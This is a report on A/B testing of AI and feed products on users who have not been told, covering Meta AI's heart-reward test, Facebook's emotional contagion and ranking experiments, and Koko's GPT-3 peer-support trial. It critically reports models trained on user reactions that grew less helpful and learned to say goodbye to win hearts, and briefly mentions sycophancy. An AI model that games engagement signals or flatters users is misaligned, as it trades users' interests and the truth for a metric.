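# A/B testing of AI products on users who have not been told: how it can harm them and how the harm can be limited

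## What an A/B test is and how one can hurt the people in it

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of its users and compares what the groups do. Web companies have long used these tests to make design decisions, and AI companies now use them to choose between versions of their models.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an A/B test of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold one of the chatbot's replies to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The company trained one version of the model to be helpful and safe, and two others with an extra reward, one weaker and one stronger, for the kind of reply that had drawn hearts before. It then randomly assigned users to the versions and compared how often they left hearts. Compared with the version without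 the extra reward, the rate was 9.7% higher with the weaker reward and 28% higher with the stronger one.

People in A/B tests seldom know that they are in one, and often it hardly matters. In one famous test, Google compared shades of blue for advertising links. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) cites this test and does not claim that every such experiment raises an ethical problem. But people also ask chatbots what to do about a marriage or a frightening symptom, and a change in how the model answers them can do more serious harm than a different shade of blue.

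### The steps of a test

A team starts from something the company wants and picks a number, called the main metric, to stand for it. Polonioli and colleagues imagine a social network that wants more advertising revenue and uses likes on the news feed as its main metric. On consumer products, the main metric is often an engagement metric, which measures how much people use the product. Han and colleagues chose hearts, a similar metric, partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Hearts were thus correlated with retention, the share of users who come back after a given time.

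Meta measures engagement more directly for its AI characters, the invented personalities that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use two metrics in *CharacterFlywheel*. To measure "engagement breadth", they divide the test week into periods, record whether each user engaged in each one, and average the results. "Engagement depth" is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at all. A version that drove away casual users could therefore score higher on depth, because only keen users would be left in the average.

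Next the team works out how many people it needs. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the groups have to be big. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise takes around 1.6 million messages in each group. (Rare harms can need far larger groups, a problem for a later section.)

Software then assigns people to groups. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a common method, which the Chinese social platform RedNote used to test an AI search model in 2026. A program turns each user's ID into a scrambled number, divides it by a fixed number and uses the remainder to pick the group. The scrambled number is unrelated to who the person is, and the same ID always gives the same result. Each version in the test is a variant, and the users who keep the existing version form the control group. RedNote gave each group 10% of its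 live traffic. Meta typically does the same with its characters and compares the groups over one week.

At the end the team has two averages and needs to know whether chance alone could have produced the gap. For hearts the sum is short. Let $p_c$ be the share of messages that got a heart in the control group, $p_t$ the share in the group with the new version, $p$ the mean of the two, and $N$ the number of messages in each group. Then

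$$z = \frac{p_t - p_c}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/N}}$$

gives the gap in units of ordinary chance variation. Han and colleagues work it out for a million messages per group. The strongly rewarded version had a rate of 0.128% against 0.1%, or 1,280 hearts against 1,000. That makes $z$ about 5.9, and chance would produce a gap so large about four times in a billion. For the weaker dose $z$ is about 2.1, and the figure is three times in a hundred. Teams commonly accept anything below five in a hundred as statistically significant.

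The smaller result is less certain than it looks, though, because the formula treats every message as independent. Meta assigned users rather than individual messages to each version, and a single user may leave dozens of hearts.

Careful teams also watch guardrail metrics and don't release a variant that makes any of them worse, even if it improves the main score. Many of these metrics, such as reply time, protect the product; a later section covers those that protect users. Meta scored helpfulness and safety outside the live test, and both scores fell as the reward for hearts increased. Helpfulness dropped 4% with the weaker reward and 16% with the stronger one. The stronger reward earned the most hearts, but Han and colleagues judged that the weaker one struck a healthier balance.

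### Why companies assign users at random

Suppose a company gives everyone a new model on a Monday, and use rises 5% that week. The cause may be the model, the start of the school term, or a rival's outage, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate them. If the company instead runs the old and new models at the same time on two groups of users, outside events like these affect both groups. If it also assigns people at random, large groups will contain about the same mix of students, night owls and lonely people. A gap between the groups is then due to the new model or to chance, and a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Letting users choose their version would bias the comparison, because people who volunteer for a new model probably differ from those who don't.

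Anthropic experienced the alternative in spring 2026, when three changes made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback.

However, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a 2026 paper on business AI platforms, notes that it is often impractical for companies to keep a comparison group of customers on an old model for long. Once everyone has the new model, the paper explains, teams have to use weaker methods that try to correct for differences afterward.

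Even a perfect A/B test usually gives only an average treatment effect, which is the mean of the main metric in the group with the new version minus the mean in the control group. This average can rise while a minority of users fares much worse. Meta's hearts, for instance, rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the effect was uneven even on the metric the company had chosen.

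### What a company can vary

The deepest change is to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and determine what the model writes. Meta's three versions differed in only one training setting, how heavily hearts counted, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. This difference alone made the model's tone bubblier and cut its follow-up questions by roughly half.

A company can also edit the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or less and the text between its actions to 25. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, InfoQ (2026) reported, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. This was an ordinary release, not an A/B test, but it gives an idea of how much a line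 or two in the system prompt can affect a model's responses.

Companies can also vary what the model remembers about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that included changes to memory, fresher data and a new use of user feedback. Ranking rules can be tested too. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long test in which half the users of a property assistant saw listings in an order chosen by a language model and half saw the old order. The new order brought more clicks and more scheduled visits. Companies can also loosen safety filters, the separate programs that block some prompts and replies, or switch on a new one, for only some users.

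New weights or a new line in the system prompt affect every reply, including those in conversations the team didn't have in mind, whereas a new button affects only the people who press it. Changes also interact. Anthropic's length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt edits, and testing one edit at a time could have missed it. After its own trouble in 2025, OpenAI wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

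### How much testing AI companies do

Meta runs an A/B test for every update of its character models and for every promising change in how it trains them, according to Nie and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI described a test on "a small number of our users" as a regular step before release. Companies run these tests partly because a model can pass every benchmark and still do badly with real users.

In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Statsig, which sells software for running A/B tests (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B*, 2025). OpenAI was already a customer. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that Statsig had played "a central role in how we ship" and that owning it would help to "accelerate experimentation". Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT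 and the coding agent Codex.

Other AI companies use the same software, among them the companion service Character.AI and the coding tool Cursor. In its review of 2025, Statsig (2025) counted 4 billion "unique end users" reached through experiments. That is about half of humanity, so the figure probably includes many people several times because they use different products. Statsig also reported that experiments and feature gates had grown two and a half times in a year. Feature gates are switches that turn a feature on for chosen users.

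Starting a test has become very easy. A product builder can set an experiment to run on half of all users by typing a request through a Statsig plugin that OpenAI lists for Codex. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a tool that the monitoring company Datadog added in November 2026 for comparing versions of AI agents on live traffic.

A test on "a small number" of users can still involve many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so a test on 1% of them would involve 12 million people.

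### Three routes to harm

The simplest way a test can hurt someone is by giving them a harmful new variant. Suppose a chatbot company tests a warmer, more agreeable model, and it encourages a user in the test group to stop taking a medicine. A user in the control group who asks the same question gets better advice from the old model. Users are assigned to the riskier model at random, and the harm stays within the test group unless the company releases the variant.

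In other tests the control group is the one at risk, because the new feature protects users. Suppose a company has built a reminder that interrupts very long sessions, and wants to know how much it helps and how much it reduces time spent. To find out, the company has to leave some users without the reminder. It can do this before release, or afterwards by giving the feature to most people and withholding it from a few, which is called a holdback or backtest. The users left out are no worse off than before, but they miss a protection they could have had, and this is harder to defend the more reason the company already has to think the protection works.

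The third way a test can hurt people is by leading the company to release a harmful variant to everyone because it won on the main metric. This can happen even when the statistics are sound, if the metric rises with the harm or fails to register it. Meta's test is a mild example. The version that received the most hearts had also learned to say goodbye for no reason, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Meta's researchers noticed, but a team that looked only at hearts would have picked that version. If that team's test had covered 1% of users, the release would have reached a hundred times as many people.

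A side effect too slight to notice in one test can build up over many. Nie and colleagues compare their work on Meta's characters to climbing a landscape, one model version at a time, where height represents engagement. A company that works this way keeps whatever raises engagement, whether or not it is good for the user.

### Consent and review in research

A university psychologist who wanted to run such an experiment would normally need informed consent and ethical review. Informed consent is agreement to take part, given freely by someone who has been told what the experiment involves and its risks. In ethical review, a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reads the plan before anyone takes part and can demand changes or reject it. Medical researchers work under similar rules.

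Product tests usually have neither. Polonioli and colleagues write that companies do not have to meet the standards that bind research institutions, and that they sometimes review experiments internally but rarely review the ethics. One reason for not telling users is that people who know about an experiment may behave differently and bias the result. A later section covers the legal question of what users agree to when they accept a product's terms and whether that counts as consent.

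AI companies check models for safety before users try them. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, it ran these checks before the A/B test, and they could block a launch. They mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model, though OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. At that stage, OpenAI did not check for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

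## Facebook's news feed experiments

Facebook's news feed is the list of posts people see when they open the site. Friends post more than anyone could read, so Facebook uses a recommender system, an AI system that chooses and orders what each user sees. It scores the posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Facebook changes the scoring continually and tests the changes on random groups of users. Few of these tests become public, but a Facebook researcher and two academics published one from January 2012. The outcry that followed led to an unusually full record of what the company did and who had reviewed it.

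### The emotional contagion study

Emotional contagion is the spread of a mood from one person to another. Psychologists had already produced it in laboratories. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether it also happens through text alone. At the time, Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University.

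From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people. The only selection condition the paper gives is that they viewed Facebook in English.

Software sorted posts from users' friends using lists of positive and negative words from a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. A single word from either list was enough to classify a post, so "I'm not happy" would count as positive. The software classified 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative, and the researchers saw none of the text.

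Two experiments ran at the same time, one hiding some positive posts from a group of users and the other hiding some negative posts from a different group. Each user's ID determined the chance, between 10% and 90%, that any given emotional post would be left out when the feed loaded. The hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could still appear in the feed on another visit. The experiments did not affect private messages.

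Each experiment needed its own control group, because positive posts are more common than negative ones. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts shortens a feed by 4.68%, while hiding a tenth of the negative ones shortens it by 2.24%. Facebook therefore hid a similar proportion of posts from each control group, chosen without regard to emotion, so the control users did not get their normal feed either.

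The outcome was what people wrote. About 155,000 users in each of the four groups posted at least once that week, and the software worked out what percentage of each person's words were positive and what percentage were negative. The changes, compared with the matching control group, were these:

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
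| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The points are percentage points, and *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, and the largest here is 0.02. The participants wrote 122 million words, or about 200 each, so hiding positive posts reduced the positive words they wrote by roughly one for every five people.

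Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

### Whether so small an effect matters

Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small, but argue that the change to the feed was mild and that mood is hard to shift because so much else in a day affects it. Their main argument is that on a network the size of Facebook in early 2013, even an effect size of *d* = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates every day. They add that the findings matter for public health because emotions are connected to physical health.

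It is fair to multiply a small average effect by Facebook's large number of users, but doing so makes the experiment harder to defend as harmless. If a slightly gloomier feed matters for public health, it also mattered for the people who got one in January 2012. The averages could also hide strong reactions among a few vulnerable people. Kramer and colleagues don't mention analyzing users with depression separately or trying to exclude them from the test.

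Pew Research Center objected that samples this large can make trivial differences statistically significant. In the previous section's formula for hearts, the same gap likewise gives a larger *z* when there are more messages.

A more basic problem is that nobody asked the users how they felt. BuzzFeed News reported that Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist who largely defended the study, thought much of the effect probably came from people expressing feelings they already had. John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, told the outlet that the word-counting program was not built for texts as short as a status update.

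Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) tested the method in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*... In four studies, they asked young adults throughout the day how they felt and compared the answers with their Facebook posts. The emotion words in the posts neither predicted the answers nor were predicted by them. When human judges rated how emotional the posts were, however, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt. The Facebook study's main strength was its size, but a large sample may not solve this problem. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, the word counts became significantly related to mood, but in three of six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction.

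Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that hiding positive posts raises the share of negative posts among those that remain. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing less good news from the effect of seeing proportionally more bad news. If the software hid half the positive posts in a typical feed, and no post counted as both positive and negative, negative posts would go from 22.4% of the feed to about 29%. Some posts did count as both, but Kramer didn't know how many when Panger asked. People may also have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different.

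The study is good evidence that Facebook slightly changed what people wrote. It is weak evidence that anyone's mood changed.

### What users had agreed to

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The paper describes no other notice and no way to opt out.

When Facebook ran the experiment in January 2012, its policy on the use of personal information dated from September 2011. *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, a case file by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, lists the uses the policy covered. These included security, location features, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends, but not research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those three in May 2012.

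When reporters noticed that the research clause was added after the experiment began, Facebook replied that it had always asked new users for permission to use their information to improve its services. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports that the company called it "complete fiction" to suggest that it had done research without permission. This reply addresses only the use of people's information, but the experiment also changed which of their friends' posts they saw. Even a policy that mentioned research would not have told them about that change.

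### Cornell's decision and the journal's response

Cornell's review board did not assess the experiment's risks. In a statement reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014), the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had access only to results, not to user data. The board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that Cornell did not need to review the project. The paper on the experiment credits Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the research, while Cornell described their early role as "initial discussions".

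The psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), had worried about the ethics but thought a board had approved it. She told a reporter that the authors had indicated that Cornell's board was satisfied, partly because Facebook filters people's feeds all the time. She decided that the journal should not second-guess the board. The journal therefore relied on Cornell, which had treated the experiment as Facebook's business.

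PNAS normally required authors to confirm that a review board had approved their study and that participants had given informed consent. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*, a formal notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. Verma stood by the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

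According to VentureBeat, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that the rules did not require Cornell to review the study. She and 32 other ethicists also defended the study in the journal *Nature*, in a dispute covered in a later section.

### Facebook's defense and apology

Kramer defended the experiment in a Facebook post. He wrote that it had "very minimally" reduced the prominence of a small percentage of posts, for one week and for about 0.04% of users. Facebook had some 800 million users around then, so 0.04% was about 320,000 people. That is consistent with the combined size of the two groups that were shown fewer emotional posts. Including the control groups, the experiment was about twice as large.

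Kramer gave two motives for the study. Facebook wanted to investigate the common worry that seeing friends' happy posts made people feel bad or left out. The company was also concerned that friends' negativity "might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook", according to ITPro's *Facebook's mood-changing news feed tests prompt apology from researchers*. Kramer admitted that the paper had not made these motives clear. The second motive concerns retention, which makes the study look more like an ordinary product test. The paper also describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

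Kramer apologized for the way the paper had described the research and for "any anxiety it caused". He wrote that the benefits of the research may not have justified all this anxiety. He also said that Facebook was improving its internal review of research, which a later section describes. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, called the experiment part of the ongoing research that companies do to test products. She apologized only for its being "poorly communicated", as Time's *Sheryl Sandberg Apologizes for Facebook News Feed Experiment* reported.

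### The "bad for the world" test

In November 2020, Facebook staff posted the results of a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described them in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based on a summary they had seen.

Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call posts with a large audience bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of visits, which the company calls sessions. The team wrote that the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a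 different approach".

In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each one down less. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first experiment, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

Facebook used sessions as a guardrail metric here, but the metric protected its own traffic and led it to reject the version that went further toward the team's goal. Any harm came from the decision that followed the test, since everyone's feed kept some posts that the stronger version would have pushed down. The weaker version still improved on the old feed by the team's own measure. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

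Fewer sessions are not necessarily bad for users. Someone who opens Facebook less may be happier with the feed or more bored by it, and the number of visits doesn't show which. The survey didn't cover how users were doing either, since it asked for their opinion of the posts.

Reducing harmful content in a feed does not always reduce visits. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the history of another ranking rule through documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. From 2017 the ranking system counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Staff proposed several times to cut the angry reaction's weight, and Facebook set it to zero in September 2020, two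 months before the other team posted its results. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

Facebook had given the angry reaction its weight in the ranking during a push for what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), the company said it would encourage people to interact more with friends and spend less time passively consuming professional content, which research suggested was bad for their mental health. But the ranking rewarded comments and reactions, which also rose with outrage. A team of Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

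### Tests that left some users unprotected

Facebook has also run tests that put the control group at risk. In one, which Haugen described to Congress, the company turned off safety measures for some users to see whether the measures worked. Merrill and Oremus report that these users saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more "sexual/shocking" content. The reported results don't show how this extra exposure affected them.

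An internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan for a larger test in countries at risk of violence. For a month, 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States would get one of three changes to slow the spread of viral posts, and 1% would be the control group. One change would limit how fast a post could travel from share to share. Another would demote posts that had already passed through at least two shares. The third would stop ranking posts higher for the interactions they were predicted to draw further down the chain of shares.

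According to the note, all three changes had "proven effects" on misinformation, and Facebook had already used the second in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The team wanted to know which change or combination worked best. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, but also sessions and other "core growth metrics". The test could still have taught the team something about safety, since one colleague commented that some of the evidence came only from the United States. But the control group would have gone without measures that the team already believed were effective, in places where inflammatory posts could lead to violence. The note gives no results.

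Merrill and Oremus describe experiments on friendships in which Facebook showed certain people more often in the feeds of randomly chosen friends, then checked whether each pair kept communicating after the boost ended. One researcher hypothesized that Facebook could bring people closer together.

### Matt Motyl's account

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Facebook's parent company, Meta, told the BBC in March 2026, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that his job between 2019 and 2023 included experiments on how to rank content in feeds. He said the experiments were "sometimes" run on hundreds of millions of people, who often had "no idea". Even 200 million people would be almost 300 times as many as in the contagion study.

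Motyl also said that when the company weighed the results, it often faced a trade-off between engagement and protecting people from harmful content. On Reels, Instagram's short-video product, safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge to release a protective feature. Those teams had a reason to refuse, he said, because toxic content gets more engagement.

Motyl gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. According to one, there was 75% more bullying and harassment in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed. That figure compares two products, not two randomly chosen groups of users, and the BBC's report does not link it, or any other harm, to a particular experiment. The only evidence for the scale of the testing is Motyl's word, although he was in a position to know. Meta denied the claims by Motyl and other insiders, and said it was wrong to suggest that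 it deliberately amplifies harmful content for money. Its quoted replies don't address the size of the experiments.

### Studies of how users felt

None of the published results from these ranking tests measure users' wellbeing. The contagion study counted words, the "bad for the world" test counted visits and demoted posts, and the test without safety measures counted what people saw. Other studies have measured how people feel, usually after having them stop using the product.

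In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of leaving Facebook in a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by US school districts. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and withheld the findings. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed (Reuters, *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram*, 2025). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied the emotional effects of leaving social media in two large randomized experiments before the 2020 US election.

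These studies address harm more directly, but they test Facebook as a whole, so they can't show whether one ranking rule is worse for people than another. People who leave for a week also know they have left, and their expectations may affect their answers.

Feed experiments can be run with users' consent. In 2020, about 23,000 users agreed to take part in one, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Researchers showed about 30% of them less content from like-minded sources and found that their political attitudes did not change.

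## Koko's test of GPT-3 on people seeking emotional support

Koko is a San Francisco nonprofit that connects people seeking emotional support with volunteers online. For a few days in October 2022, it ran an experiment in which the volunteers could send replies drafted by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The experiment was much smaller than Facebook's tests, in which most people were just checking their feeds.

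### How the service worked

Koko grew out of a method that its co-founder Rob Morris and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (2018) describes how a user anonymously posts a problem along with their most negative take on it, and other users reply with a more hopeful view, called a "re-think". In an early study this worked better than expressive writing, an exercise already known to improve wellbeing. New users first took a short tutorial based on cognitive behavioral therapy. As its users got younger, Koko switched to one that put more emphasis on empathy and optimism. By January 2023, Koko said more than 2 million people had used its services, most of them adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023).

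A program called Koko Bot managed the exchange on the chat platform Discord. A reporter tried it for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The bot asked for a topic, a description of the problem and the "most negative thought" about it, then sent the answers to another user. Meanwhile, it invited the reporter to help someone who was having trouble loving themselves. The reporter could pick an opening such as "I've been there" and add a few sentences. The helpers could therefore be people who had just asked for help themselves.

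*Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Koko's GPT-3 feature, based on a video that Morris posted. A helper could write a reply alone or choose "With Koko", which brought up a full draft from a version of GPT-3 with extra training for such posts. The helper could send the draft, edit it or discard it. In the video, Morris used the feature to answer someone who was struggling to become a better person. The draft opened with "I hear you" and ended by telling the person that they were not alone.

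### What Morris announced

Morris described the experiment on January 6, 2023, in a Twitter thread that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". He wrote that Koko had used GPT-3 on about 30,000 messages and that recipients rated the AI-assisted ones higher than those humans wrote alone (*p* < .001, meaning that chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times). He also said that response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

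Even so, Koko had withdrawn the feature "pretty quickly". Morris explained, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." He wrote that simulated empathy felt empty because a machine has no experience of life and makes no real effort. He compared it to getting an e-card instead of a card someone had gone to a store to buy.

It is unclear how many AI-assisted messages people received. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* gives the number sent as 30,000. (OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT when Koko ran the test.) But according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered the feature on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted about half the time, which would mean around 15,000 messages. The average recipient got between four and eight.

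### Who knew what

The thread got more than 8 million views, and many readers took "people" to mean the recipients. On that reading, Koko had let thousands of people in distress believe a human had written to them, and those people lost faith in the messages when they found out. Early reports repeated this interpretation. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* said Koko had run the experiment "without informing recipients". *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reported that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned how Koko had produced them.

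The next day Morris gave a different account, tweeting that the feature was "opt-in" and that "everyone knew about the feature" while it was live, as quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023). He told Vice that recipients had known from the start that a machine had helped to write the messages. NBC News's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) quotes the notice they saw: "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) also states that every assisted message came with this kind of notice.

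Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) took him to mean the helpers. Either way, the corrected account does not describe recipients discovering the truth and their ratings then collapsing. Koko seems to have dropped the feature because its staff found the replies formulaic.

The corrected account also comes from Morris, and "everyone knew" overstates what people knew. Only helpers could opt in to the feature. Graber-Stiehl (2023) reported in *Nature* that helpers saw the disclaimer "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond" before each draft, but did not know that GPT-3 had written the draft. Recipients could opt out only by leaving the message unread.

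The notice also did not mention an experiment or how much of a reply the bot had written. Recipients already knew Koko Bot as the program that asked them questions and offered helpers stock phrases such as "I've been there". When they read that a reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", they could easily have assumed that the bot had supplied one of these phrases, when it might have written every word. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's Discord server promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

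### How much the ratings show

Morris told NBC News that he had no official data to share. He gave a *p*-value but not the size of the difference, which may have been as small as the effects in Facebook's contagion study.

He also didn't mention random assignment. Helpers chose whether to use a draft, so this may not have been a strict A/B test. Those who chose "With Koko" may have been weaker writers, or may have used it mainly for posts that were easy to answer, and either would distort the comparison. Recipients may also have liked the speed of the replies more than the wording.

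The result is still believable. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) cites an experiment in which people preferred AI replies to help-seeking messages over replies from peer counselors when they did not know the source. That experiment also suggests that Koko could have learned a good deal without testing on people who were waiting for help. The paper's researchers considered a live experiment but decided against it because it might cause harm, citing the controversy over Koko. They used public transcripts of counseling sessions instead.

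Before Koko ran its test, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*... (2022) had described a more cautious one, a randomized trial with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a service similar to Koko. Some of the volunteers got feedback from an AI system on how to make their replies more empathetic. For safety reasons, the researchers measured only how much empathy the replies expressed, not how the people seeking support reacted to them, so the trial couldn't show whether the replies helped anyone.

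### The risk to people in distress

There is no documented case of Koko's test hurting anyone, but an average rating would be a poor way to find one. Suppose one in a thousand assisted replies made a desperate person feel worse. That would be 15 to 30 replies, too few to change the average much, and the people who received them might not have rated them.

Alex John London, a research ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how Koko had made sure that the participants "were not the most vulnerable users in acute psychological crisis". Morris told NBC News that Koko always directs users at higher risk to crisis lines and that it closely monitored the responses during the test. He did not say how many people at risk the screening missed.

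The other safeguard was that a helper had to approve every draft, but helpers were not professionals. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that peer support can be very effective when people have suitable training, but Koko's users don't get that training. The faster replies that Morris reported as a benefit also suggest that many helpers spent little time checking the drafts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether Koko was "foisting all of the accountability" for harmful suggestions onto the helpers.

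Replies from untrained humans carry risks too. When a reporter asked Koko's users about an uncommunicative partner, they said to dump him and "tell him he sucks". GPT-3 may well have made the average reply safer, but Koko had not established this before the test, and no outside body had reviewed the plan.

Morris argued that the test "imposed no further risk to users" and involved no deception. He said it would have been exempt from the usual consent rules if a university had run it, partly because Koko collected no names or contact details. Edwards reports that Morris also cited the lack of any plan to publish the results. These points concern privacy, but the danger was that a reply could hurt the person reading it, which anonymity does not prevent. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the use of AI without informing users "grossly unethical" and noted that no psychiatric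 or psychological group had verified that it worked or set out its risks.

### What the wrong would be if nobody was hurt

Koko may have wronged people in distress by exposing them to a risk without asking them. A good outcome doesn't answer this objection, because Koko could not have known the outcome when it started the test.

Another objection is that recipients got something different from what Koko had promised. Morris's own thread strongly supports this, since he wrote there that machines "aren't taking time out of their day to think about you". If a kind message is worth having partly because someone took the time to think about you, then a recipient who was touched by an unedited GPT-3 draft was mistaken about what touched them, and their high rating is not evidence that Koko treated them well.

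In Koko's defense, a human chose to answer each post and approved the reply, and the notice mentioned the bot. Recipients who only wanted useful words may have lost nothing. The objection is strongest where helpers sent the bot's drafts unchanged, and Koko has not said how often they did.

Helpers may also have benefited less from giving support. Koko describes its peer support as "helping others to help yourself", the idea being that people benefit from thinking through someone else's problem. A helper who sends a ready-made reply does less of this thinking. Morris reported no measure of how the feature affected helpers.

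After the criticism, Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss ethical review for future work. Morris told NBC News he was looking for a way to have an outside board review product changes. Koko later wrote on the jobs site Built In LA that everything it does starts with "ethical commitments, third party review and the willingness to change".

### The trial with young people in crisis

Koko had already run randomized trials with academics. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested an automated way to get Koko users in crisis to use crisis services in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*... In August and September 2022, shortly before the GPT-3 test, Koko ran another trial on people who might be at risk of harming themselves. That trial was criticized in 2023, after the dispute over GPT-3.

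The participants were 18 to 25 years old and had used words on social media that suggested a crisis. The platforms sent them to Koko, where a chatbot asked what they were struggling with. If the answer indicated a risk, Koko randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The control group got the usual response, the number of a crisis hotline. The other group got a questionnaire, designed to take one minute, about what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. It had pictures of cats between the questions and ended with details of a hotline and a "safety plan" to save as a screenshot.

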